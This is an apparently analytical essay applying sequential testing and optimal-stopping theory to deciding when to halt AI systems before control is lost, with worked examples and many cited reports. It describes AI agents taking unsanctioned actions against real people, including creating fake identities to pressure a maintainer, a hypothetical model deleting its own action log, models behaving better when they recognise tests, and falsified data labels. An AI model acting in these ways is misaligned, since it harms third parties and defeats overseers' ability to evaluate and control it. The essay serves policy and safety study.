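# When to halt AI as evidence of danger builds and the chance to regain control shrinks

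## The decision to halt and the ideas needed to model it

A halt is an order that stops the training or operation of AI systems at scale. A government or laboratory that suspects its systems are dangerous can give the order at once or wait for better evidence. Statisticians have studied such choices since the 1940s as problems of sequential testing and optimal stopping, in which evidence arrives piece by piece and someone has to decide when to stop collecting it and act. In most of that theory, the time available is unlimited. But the power to halt AI systems may disappear during the wait, and even excellent evidence would then come too late.

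In November 2026 the administration of California's governor proposed giving state officials this sort of power. They could halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News report based on an Anadolu Agency account. The proposal needs the legislature's approval to take effect. Suppose an office with this power exists, and an outside auditor tells it that, during a test, a model used by thousands of companies deleted part of the log of its own actions. The developer blames a fault in the test set-up and may well be right. The office expects to know much more in a year, when it will have several more audits and better tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. But by then the model will also run in more data centres, hold more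 passwords and write more of the code that keeps those data centres going, so a halt order that would work today might fail.

### The evidence dilemma

This difficulty is an instance of the "evidence dilemma", a term from the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific survey that governments initiated at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), again describes how AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the same formulation for the state's debate.

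People who accept the dilemma still draw opposite advice from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues against waiting to pause later, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities. It therefore favors conservative limits and a stop before anyone has trained the dangerous system. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that governors should need objective, verifiable findings before they invoke emergency powers over AI, and that a laboratory's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. Much of the disagreement is about how likely it is that verified findings will arrive while an order to halt would still work. People who want to stop before training are betting that the findings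 will come too late or never be clear.

There is also a dispute about whether waiting produces evidence at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding evidence before any action can make that evidence harder to gather. If that is right, the office in the example should not assume it will know more next year unless somebody is running the audits.

In the statement by Bengio and colleagues, the drawback of waiting is the harm done in the meantime. A body with the power to halt AI may also lose that power while it waits. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause it. That judgement predates the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI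 models. According to Law360, in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, members of Congress from both parties cited the hack in July 2026 when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

### Four outcomes

The office does not know whether the model is dangerous, and it can halt or not halt. That makes four outcomes.

| | The systems are dangerous | The systems are safe |
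|---|---|---|
| The office halts them in time | Right halt: loss 0 | False halt: loss C |
| The office never halts them, or orders the halt too late | Missed halt: loss B | Rightly no halt: loss 0 |

If the deleted log was an early sign of a model that would later have escaped its operators, an order to halt today is a right halt, and an order that comes after the escape is a missed halt. If the test set-up was at fault, an order today is a false halt, and leaving the model alone is correct. Each loss measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same column. A right halt therefore scores zero, even though it also switches off useful services, because no better action was available when the systems were dangerous.

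C is easy to underrate. It includes the medicine, research and commerce that the halted systems would have supported, and possibly some of the office's authority. According to the Cato Institute's essay, after the COVID-19 pandemic Michigan's supreme court struck down the law under which the governor had prolonged emergency declarations, and Pennsylvania's voters capped such declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. If the public came to see a halt as a blunder, it could react similarly, and C would then include a weaker power to halt the next system. The public may also find it hard to tell a right halt from a false one, because halted systems produce little new evidence of whether they were dangerous.

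B may be far larger than C, but that alone does not determine whether to halt. As long as a halt is certain to work, halting now and never halting are equally good at odds of C/B, the break-even odds. The office can also wait and perhaps halt later. To value that option, it has to know how evidence changes the odds and how fast the chance to regain control is shrinking.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

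The odds of danger are the probability that the systems are dangerous divided by the probability that they are safe, so a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is if the systems are dangerous than if they are safe. Bayes's rule then takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose audits find something like the deleted log in 60 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones (these figures, like the others about the office, are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 3:9 and the probability from 10 to 25 percent. A clean audit would have lowered the probability to about 5 percent, because 40 percent of dangerous models and 80 percent of safe ones have clean audits, a likelihood ratio of one half.

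The ratio compares how often dangerous and safe models produce a result, so a result that both produce equally often carries no information, whether it is alarming or reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. Suppose a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and so passes 76 percent of audits, compared with 80 percent for a safe model. A clean audit then has a ratio of 0.95 and lowers the office's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 percent to about 9.5. An incident is also weaker evidence, with a ratio of only 1.2. The office therefore can't count on better evidence next year unless the tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

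Likelihood ratios from several observations multiply only if the observations are independent given the true state. For example, two audits that share a faulty set-up provide little more evidence than one.

### Hazard and survival chance

The hazard, λ, is the rate at which the ability to halt dangerous systems disappears, given that it has not disappeared yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same notion to catastrophe, which he takes to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In his example, the hazard is 0.01 a month, so twelve months add up to 0.12. The chance that a catastrophe happens during those twelve months is then about 11 percent, from the formula 1 − e^(−0.12). Unlike probabilities, hazards add over time. By the same formula, a probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

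The survival chance, S(t), is the probability, if the systems are dangerous, that a halt ordered at time t still works. When a halt today is certain to work,

S(t) = exp(−total hazard from now until t),

and with Gan's numbers S is about 0.89 after a year. The recovery window is the period during which the order would still restore human control, and S(t) is the chance that it is still open. Both quantities are conditional on danger. An office that puts danger at 25 percent, and faces this hazard, should expect to lose control within the year with a probability of about 0.25 × 0.11, or just under 3 percent.

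Different patterns of monthly hazard can produce the same chance of surviving a year. A hazard of 0.01 in every month and a hazard of zero for eleven months followed by 0.12 in the twelfth both leave S at 0.89. But in the second case, the office can study its evidence for eleven months at no risk if it knows that the hazard will rise in the twelfth.

S may also start below 1. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the United States could stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes building the missing capacity in advance, and calls the technical, legal and institutional means of halting on demand an "Off Switch". Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,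 a nonprofit that expects catastrophe by default, and they want the switch because they expect to need a halt. But a switch that keeps working also lowers the hazard, which makes waiting less risky, so people who would rather wait for evidence also have a strong reason to build one.

### Wald's test and optimal stopping

The standard way to test a hypothesis used to begin with choosing a sample size. By Milton Friedman's later account, a US Navy captain complained during the Second World War that this wasted shells, because an experienced officer watching a trial of two projectiles could often see the winner long before the last scheduled round. Friedman and his colleague W. Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald developed sequential analysis, in which the number of observations depends on the results as they come in (Encyclopedia of Mathematics,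 *Sequential analysis*). He published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

Wald's sequential probability ratio test multiplies the likelihood ratios together and continues until the product crosses one of two lines. The investigator sets the lines by choosing which risks of error to accept, a freedom Wald (1945) stresses in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*. If the office accepts a 5 percent chance of condemning a safe model and a 10 percent chance of clearing a dangerous one, the upper line is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and the lower line is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Whenever the product reaches 18, the record is at least 18 times as probable under danger as under safety, so the test is at least 18 times as likely to condemn a dangerous model as a safe one. With the audit figures above, three incidents in a row (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) would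 condemn the model, and four clean audits in a row (1/16) would clear it.

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1950) later explained that the proof relied on a problem in which each observation adds the same cost. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treated that problem in general form. It attached costs to wrong actions and to sampling, and characterised the best stopping rule, with explicit solutions for two actions and a linear cost. This version suits the office better than one based on error rates, because B and C are costs of wrong actions.

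It is also an early case of optimal stopping, the general method of comparing the value of stopping now with the best that waiting can bring. A driver who passes a free parking space weighs it against what he can expect further on, including the chance of finding nothing. For the office, write o for the current odds, o′ for the odds after the next observation, and L(t, o) for the expected loss from halting at time t. The smallest expected loss it can achieve is

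V(t, o) = min{ L(t, o), E[V(t + 1, o′)] }.

The second term covers every plan that begins by waiting, including halting next month, halting in three years and never halting. If there is a last date for deciding, one solves the equation by working backwards from that date.

Wald's lines stay at the same height because only the odds distinguish one moment from another. There are two possible states, every observation has the same distribution and the same cost, and the supply of observations never runs out. A tester at even odds after two observations faces the same future as one at even odds after two hundred, so the best choice is the same for both. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) describes constant boundaries as optimal under these conditions.

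A deadline removes that reason. A tester at even odds with ten days left can learn much less before the end than one at even odds with ten years left. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the boundary falls over time when the horizon is finite, even if the cost of waiting is constant. They also prove that if this cost can vary freely over time, any stopping region can be optimal for some pattern of cost. The quality of a halting rule therefore depends on how accurately it accounts for changes in the danger of waiting. A deadline alone is not a reason to decide early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that when every decision before a fixed deadline earns the same reward, the best test shifts its decisions towards the deadline.

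The closest published problem to the office's is about hiring. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies an employer who watches a noisy interview and may make an offer at any time, while the candidate may take another job at a random moment, sooner if the candidate is good. In the office's problem, a halt takes the place of the offer. Halting gains B if the systems are dangerous and loses C if they are safe, and the opportunity to halt vanishes only if they are dangerous. The paper shows that rejecting a candidate early never helps, since the employer loses nothing by continuing to watch instead. Likewise, the office never has to declare a model safe as long as evidence is free, so it needs only one threshold where Wald needed two. This halting threshold is the odds of danger at which halting at once becomes better than waiting for more evidence.

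### Assumptions at the start

The first models rest on simplifying assumptions that later sections relax. The AI systems are either dangerous or safe throughout, so no update or further training makes a safe system dangerous. Gathering evidence has no downside of its own, so waiting is harmful only because the chance of survival shrinks. A halt is permanent, although the California proposal would have officials rescind an order once the danger has passed, and laboratories paused and resumed work in 2026.

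The fourth assumption is that control can be lost only if the systems are dangerous. This is not literally true. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights (the numbers that make it work), and this applies to harmless models too. The assumption does limited damage, because an office would have no reason to halt a safe system. But it hides the fact that if control over safe systems can also be lost, a loss of control is weaker evidence that the systems are dangerous.

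In the first models, an order also takes effect as soon as the office gives it. Given Colgan and colleagues' findings on electricity, this may be the least realistic simplification in these models, and a later section adds a delay.

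## Comparing a halt now with one more period of evidence

It helps to start without the option of waiting, so that the office either halts today or never halts. Let p be the probability that the systems are dangerous and S the chance that an order given today still works. If the office never halts, its expected loss is p × B. If it halts, it loses B when the systems are dangerous and the order fails, and C when they are safe, so its expected loss is p × (1 − S) × B + (1 − p) × C. Halting has the smaller loss when p × S × B exceeds (1 − p) × C. Dividing both sides by 1 − p turns the probability into odds and gives the break-even rule:

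halt rather than never halt if odds × S × B > C.

Suppose a missed halt does 100 times as much harm as a false one and the order is certain to work. The office should then halt whenever the odds that a halt is needed are above 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 percent. At a probability of 2 percent, 49 of every 50 halts would be false, but they would still be worth ordering because the one correct halt would prevent 100 units of harm and the 49 false ones would cause 49.

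If S is only one half, the odds have to reach 1 to 50. An office that has already lost half its power to halt AI therefore needs stronger evidence than before, because a false halt does as much harm as ever and a justified one works only half the time. But an office that expects to lose some of that power has a reason to act sooner.

### What goes into B and C

The losses B and C are both measured against the world after a halt. B is how much worse the world would be after a loss of control, and C is how much better it would be with safe AI. Anything that improves life in the halted world therefore raises B and lowers C. For example, if medicine and the economy would keep improving without the halted systems, we would lose less from a false halt and more from a loss of control.

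*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts figures on this trade-off for the extreme case in which dangerous AI kills everyone. In its first model, a society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by a rate g each year and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. The society should stop once a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about 6 times a year's consumption. If g is 10 percent and δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the society should stop at once. If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and the society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

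How long the society runs the AI depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. At γ = 1 the society runs the AI for 40 years, grows 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 it stops after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes with γ.

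Jones's second model is closer to the office's choice. In it, society adopts AI permanently or not at all, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Jones calculates the largest risk worth accepting. At that risk, adopting and refraining are equally good, so the corresponding odds are the break-even odds, and we can calculate B/C from them.

| What safe AI would bring | γ | Largest acceptable risk | B/C |
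|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 1.01 | 35% | 1.9 |
| 10 percent growth | 2 | 4.9% | 19 |
| 10 percent growth | 3 | 1.9% | 52 |
| 10 percent growth, death rate halved | 3 | 26.5% | 2.8 |
| Infinite consumption, future discounted less | 3 | 0.9% | 110 |
| Infinite consumption, future discounted less, death rate halved | 3 | 91% | 0.1 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about a thousand only because AI also halves the death rate in one of them. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are both measured in years of life, whereas extra consumption soon stops adding much. Giving the future more weight makes extinction worse, but it also makes the longer lives of future generations more valuable. So a ratio of 100, which the example below uses, is near the cautious end of Jones's range. Someone who expects safe AI to double human lifespans should use a far smaller ratio.

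In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner acting for humanity, with what they consider realistic risk aversion, would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. The planner might forgo transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. In their analysis, this conclusion reverses only if people's wellbeing can rise without limit as they consume more.

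People may survive a loss of control, which would make B smaller than in these models. But Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and for them B should be larger.

C depends heavily on whether the halt is permanent. Gan estimates the effects of a milder policy, in which a laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research and later resumes development. In one version, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, including everything from the first two years, and the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent. These are scenario figures based on other forecasters' judgements, and Gan does not convert risk into money, so C/B cannot be calculated from them. They do suggest that a permanent halt sacrifices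 a lot to gain time.

A later extension of Jones's model adds a pause during which the yearly risk falls. It originally found that not pausing was best in several cases. A correction in August 2025 reported that the code had found local rather than global optima, and that for some of the values the published table got wrong, the best pause was longer than zero. This mistake is easy to repeat because a short pause can be worse than none while a long one is better than both.

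### One wait, worked by hand

In this example, the office can wait one period for a test result before making a final decision. The probability of danger is 2 percent, C/B is 1/100, and a halt today is certain to work. The test will flag 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. All values are in units of B, and never halting is worth zero.

A halt now gains 1 if the systems are dangerous and loses 0.01 if they are safe:

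0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0102.

If the office waits and halts only on a flag, a right halt requires danger, a flag and surviving control. Write s for the survival chance after the wait. The plan is worth

0.02 × 0.8 × s − 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.016s − 0.00098.

Waiting wins if this exceeds 0.0102, that is, if s exceeds about 0.70.

The plan also makes sense once the result is in. A flag multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:49 to 8:49 (a probability of 14 percent). A clean result lowers them to about 1:220, well below the break-even odds of 1:100.

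If control is certain to last, waiting is worth 0.0150, nearly 50% more than halting now. Waiting avoids nine in ten false halts, which saves 0.0088, but it lets through the dangerous systems that pass the test, which loses 0.0040. With Gan's illustrative hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance that control lasts a year, s, is 0.89, and waiting is worth 0.0133, still more than halting now. If s is one half, waiting is worth only 0.0070 and the office should halt.

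The 0.70 is easy to misread because s is conditional on danger. It corresponds to an overall chance of only 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 percent, that the office loses control of dangerous systems during the wait. Waiting stops being worthwhile at this level of risk, though an official who heard only the 0.6 percent figure might well conclude that waiting was safe.

Changing the test, and then the prior, gives very different answers:

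| Case | Halt now | Wait, then halt on a flag | Waiting wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger 2%, test flags 80% and 10% | 0.0102 | 0.016s − 0.00098 | s > 0.70 |
| Danger 2%, test flags 60% and 20% | 0.0102 | 0.012s − 0.00196 | never |
| Danger 1%, test flags 80% and 10% | 0.0001 | 0.008s − 0.00099 | s > 0.14 |

The weaker test has the same error rates as the audits in the opening example. A clean audit halves the odds from 1:49 to 1:98, which is still just above 1:100. The office would therefore halt whatever the audit found, so waiting gains it nothing even if control is certain to last, and is strictly worse than halting now if control may be lost.

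At a prior of 1 percent, halting now and never halting are almost equally good, and one good test is most valuable in this case. The office loses almost nothing by waiting for the result, so it should wait even if control of dangerous systems would more likely than not be gone by then.

For a test that flags a fraction a of dangerous systems and b of safe ones, the survival chance that waiting has to beat is

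s* = [1 − (1 − b) × (C/B) ÷ odds] ÷ a.

As the odds of danger rise, s* rises too. It passes 1 when the odds exceed (C/B) × (1 − b)/(1 − a), which for the stronger test corresponds to a probability of danger of about 4.3 percent. Above that level, even a clean result would leave the odds above break-even, so the office should halt now however slowly it is losing control. If the office can wait more than once, the timing of the hazard matters as well as its total.

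### Option value and two irreversibilities

The idea that keeping a decision open has extra value comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. Their typical case is a wilderness that someone wants to develop. Developers who wait can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness once they have built. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison misses. Economists call this quasi-option value. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so it exists only if there is something to learn.

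In the office's example, with s equal to 1, this value is 0.0150 − 0.0102, or about 0.0048. The argument favours waiting because a permanent halt irreversibly gives up the option to continue. People who invoke irreversibility in debates about AI usually mean that a loss of control would be permanent, which is a reason to halt sooner. Both concerns apply to the office, since it may lose the option to halt if it waits.

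*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how closely two such irreversibilities can balance. In its example, a policy to end a pollutant's emissions has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. By a standard calculation, adopting the policy today has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and adopting it only if the harm is high is worth about $0.09 billion more. If the pollutant clears from the environment at 1 percent a year instead of 2, the damage is harder to undo, and adopting the policy today is worth $0.16 billion more than waiting.

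Widening the range of possible harm to $0 and $40, with the same average, makes waiting much more attractive. Pindyck traces this to the "good news principle" that only the good outcome affects the value of waiting, because society would regret having paid for the policy in that case. Likewise, in the office's example, waiting helps only when clean results lead the office to spare safe systems, because after a flag it orders the halt it would have ordered anyway.

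We can separate the two effects in the office's case by supposing that it waits but learns nothing. With s at 0.89, waiting would lower the value of a halt from 0.0102 to 0.0080, a loss of 0.0022 from reduced control. The test then raises the value of waiting to 0.0133, so the information adds about 0.0053. At s = 0.70, the loss and the gain are almost exactly equal, at about 0.0060 each.

Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that, in environmental policy, the economic irreversibility from sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweighs the irreversibility of the damage. Assuming the same of AI would be rash, because B may be enormous and the chance to halt may vanish within a year. But political inflexibility is still relevant, because a halt counts as permanent in this calculation if officials could lawfully lift it but never would.

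### When the prospect of learning justifies acting earlier

Many people think it is prudent to cut back on something if science will soon reveal how dangerous it is. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) works out when this is correct. It compares two societies that consume a possibly toxic good and face the same risk, with damage that grows with total consumption. The societies differ only in that one expects to learn more about the toxicity before it chooses its second-period consumption.

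Two effects pull that society in opposite directions. Better information will let it choose more efficiently later, so it expects to be better off and can afford to consume more today. But its later consumption will also respond to the news, which makes the future more variable and gives it a reason to hold back. The first effect depends on risk aversion, A, and the second on prudence, P, the strength of the motive to save against an uncertain future. In terms of the utility function v,

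A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

For small risks, or risks with only two possible outcomes, expecting to learn more reduces consumption today if P is greater than 2A and increases it if P is less. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, it reduces consumption when γ < 1. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative signal cuts present consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 when society cannot undo past consumption. At γ = 2, more information raises present consumption unless the constraint on undoing past consumption binds, in which case consumption could rise or fall.

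So in this model, the expectation of learning weakens the case for early prevention at the same values of γ that make Jones's society cautious about extinction. These results are compatible because Jones compares the danger with the benefits, while Gollier and colleagues examine how the prospect of new information changes the case for prevention. In their review *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich conclude that precaution based on future learning has a weak economic basis because effects other than irreversibility also influence the decision.

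Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that this pessimism goes too far. The condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, they argue, so its failure does not show that learning favours less caution. They also restate Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result that when the choice is all or nothing, the prospect of learning favours the action that keeps options open, even if waiting has drawbacks.

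The older result is more relevant here because the office's choice is all or nothing. The results on prudence would matter more to a regulator deciding how widely a laboratory may deploy a model while tests continue. For the office, a permanent halt is worth 0.0102 however good next year's test will be, because after halting the office would never use the result. A better test can only raise the value of waiting. The prospect of learning is therefore never a reason to impose a permanent halt sooner, though the prospect of losing control is.

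That changes if the office can lift a halt. Suppose it could stop the systems, test them while they are off, and restart them after a clean result, and lose nothing by doing so. This plan is worth 0.0150, the same as waiting with control guaranteed, and more than waiting whenever s is below 1. "Act, then learn" is then the flexible plan, and the remaining question is how much loss the office should accept for a temporary halt.

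### "Information is free" and "the harm is irreversible"

The test itself is free in this example, but waiting for it loses 0.02 × (1 − s) because a later halt is less likely to work. Even a perfect test, which flagged every dangerous system and no safe one, would make waiting worth only 0.02s, so it would justify the wait only if s exceeded 0.51. The audit that flags 60 percent of dangerous systems and 20 percent of safe ones is worth nothing at any s. The argument for waiting because information is free holds when control is likely to last and a clean result would really persuade the office to leave the systems running.

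The irreversibility of the harm is not enough to show that the office must halt now. B already includes that permanence, and the harm is just as permanent at s = 0.89, where halting now is worth 0.0031 less than waiting. The timing should depend on how much of the harm waiting would allow. An argument from irreversibility alone would justify a halt at any probability of danger, however small, and would ignore the benefits lost in a permanent false halt.

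In this example, uncertainty about s, or how fast control is slipping away, doesn't justify assuming the worst, because the two possible mistakes lose almost the same amount. An office that waits because it believes s is 0.89, when it is really 0.5, loses 0.0032. One that halts because it believes s is 0.5, when it is really 0.89, loses 0.0031. Since the value of waiting rises in a straight line with s, only the average of the office's estimates matters. If it considers 0.5 and 0.89 equally likely, the average is 0.695 and it should halt, though by a very small margin.

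## Estimating how much each period of waiting teaches

In the worked example, the office knew how often its test flagged dangerous systems and how often it flagged safe ones. With real findings, the office has to estimate both rates, and modest changes in the estimates can greatly change the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a test in July 2026 that shows how large this effect can be.

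### From a finding to a likelihood ratio

AISI set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

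The overall rate of ten runs in 122, or 8 percent, doesn't describe any one of the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one out of 35, and the other five models for none out of 44. An office with a question about one model should start from that model's runs. The calculation below uses Mythos 5's rate of nine in 43. All its other inputs are assumptions, so the result is not an estimate of how dangerous Mythos 5 is.

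Suppose the office starts at a probability of danger of 2 percent, or odds of 1:49. Suppose also that a dangerous model takes unsanctioned actions in 20 percent of such runs and a safe one in 5 percent. A run with such an action then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a run without one has a ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the runs were independent, the office could multiply them all:

(0.20/0.05)^9 × (0.80/0.95)^34 ≈ 760.

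That would raise the probability of danger from 2 to 94 percent. Counting actions instead of runs would be even less reasonable, because a factor of 4 for each of Mythos 5's 17 actions multiplies to about 17 billion.

The runs were not independent, though. AISI warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one sustained effort by one agent. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. The runs also shared a set-up. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, because in some runs the agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed to solve the challenge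 properly.

### Repeated tests and independent tests

Suppose, as a further assumption, there is a 30 percent chance that this set-up would drive even a safe model to misbehave in 20 percent of runs. The likelihood ratio of the whole series is then

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/760) ≈ 3.3,

and the probability of danger rises from 2 percent to about 6, instead of 94. More runs would hardly help. However many the office adds, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.3, because no number of repetitions can rule out that the set-up is to blame. A second test with a separately designed set-up and an equally bad result would multiply the odds by 3.3 again and bring the probability to 18 percent.

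A later experiment suggests that the set-up can matter a great deal. AISI simulated a similar challenge, with no real system within reach, and ran it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This drop is a reason to assume that many tolerably safe models would misbehave without a ban. An attack despite a clear ban should be stronger evidence, with a higher likelihood ratio, because few safe models would make one.

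Repeated runs can measure how often a particular model misbehaves in a particular situation, and a thousand runs would measure this very precisely. But the office would still have to guess how often models with that rate go on to escape control, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous in this way from which to estimate it. The nearest substitute is the "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a hidden fault or objective. If auditors who don't know which models have the fault find it in 16 of the 20 that do, the office has some basis for assuming a detection rate of 80 percent. That estimate is reliable only to the extent that faults put in by researchers resemble those that arise on their own.

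### The evidence rate

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes the logarithm of the odds a convenient scale for measuring how fast the office learns. The evidence rate, I, is the average growth per year of the logarithm of the odds when the systems are in fact dangerous. For n independent tests a year, each of which flags a fraction a of dangerous systems and b of safe ones,

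I = n × [a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))].

The bracket averages over the two results a dangerous system can produce, a flag or a misleading clean result. It is 1.36 for the stronger test in the worked example, which flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, and 0.38 for the audits that flag 60 and 20 percent. Four independent audits a year therefore provide slightly more evidence than one strong test. With one strong test a year, an office that begins at 1:49 will typically take almost three years to reach even odds, because ln 49 is about 3.9 and each test adds an average of 1.36. Chance can make this much shorter or longer.

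Under the assumptions above, a series of 43 runs would raise the logarithm of the odds by an average of 6.0 if the runs were independent, but by only 0.96 if there were a 30 percent chance that the set-up is to blame. Continuing the series forever would add only another 0.24, while a new series with an independent set-up would add another 0.96. Once an office with a fixed budget has a few dozen runs of one kind of test, it should generally spend its budget on new kinds.

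Incidents in ordinary use arrive at irregular times, so they need a slightly different formula. If dangerous systems cause visible incidents at an average rate of r per year and safe ones at a rate of u,

I = r × ln(r/u) − (r − u).

If dangerous systems cause two incidents a year and safe ones cause one every two years (invented figures again), I is 1.27. The second term accounts for quiet periods, which are also evidence. A year without an incident would multiply the odds that the system is dangerous by e^(−1.5), or 0.22, provided dangerous systems do cause visible incidents.

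These figures all depend on the error rates staying fixed. An office that plans to wait three years is relying on its tests to work about as well on the third year's models as on today's, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will. A later section combines I with the hazard to find the halting threshold, and that calculation will overstate the value of waiting if the office uses this year's I for every later year.

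### When dangerous systems look safe

Let h be the chance that a dangerous system behaves in tests exactly as a safe one would. However many clean results the office collects, they cannot reduce the odds of danger to less than h times their starting value, because a system that always passes for safe would produce them all. If h is one half, an office that starts at 1:49 can never get below 1:98. The break-even odds in the worked example are 1:100, so no number of clean results would justify this office leaving the systems running.

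The table shows what we learn from one result of the stronger test at three values of h. The probability of danger starts at 2 percent.

| Chance that a dangerous system passes for safe (h) | Dangerous systems flagged | Danger after a flag | Danger after a clean result | Average growth of the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 14% | 0.5% | 1.36 |
| 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.2% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 17% | 3% | 1.8% | 0.02 |

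At h = 50 percent, the test still flags dangerous systems more than four times as often as safe ones. But this office would halt after either result, so the test is useless to it, like the weaker audit in the worked example. At h = 90 percent, the test is of almost no use to anyone.

Nobody has measured h, but it could rise as models get better at recognising tests, because some behave differently when they recognise one. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, September 2025) describes an experiment that altered the reasoning models write out before they act. Models took fewer covert actions when this reasoning showed awareness of a test, and more when it did not.

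Apollo ran into the problem again a year later, when it had three days to examine a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taken at face value, this is a two-hundredfold improvement. But in 41 percent of samples, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51 percent. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, in effect judging their likelihood ratio to be close to 1.

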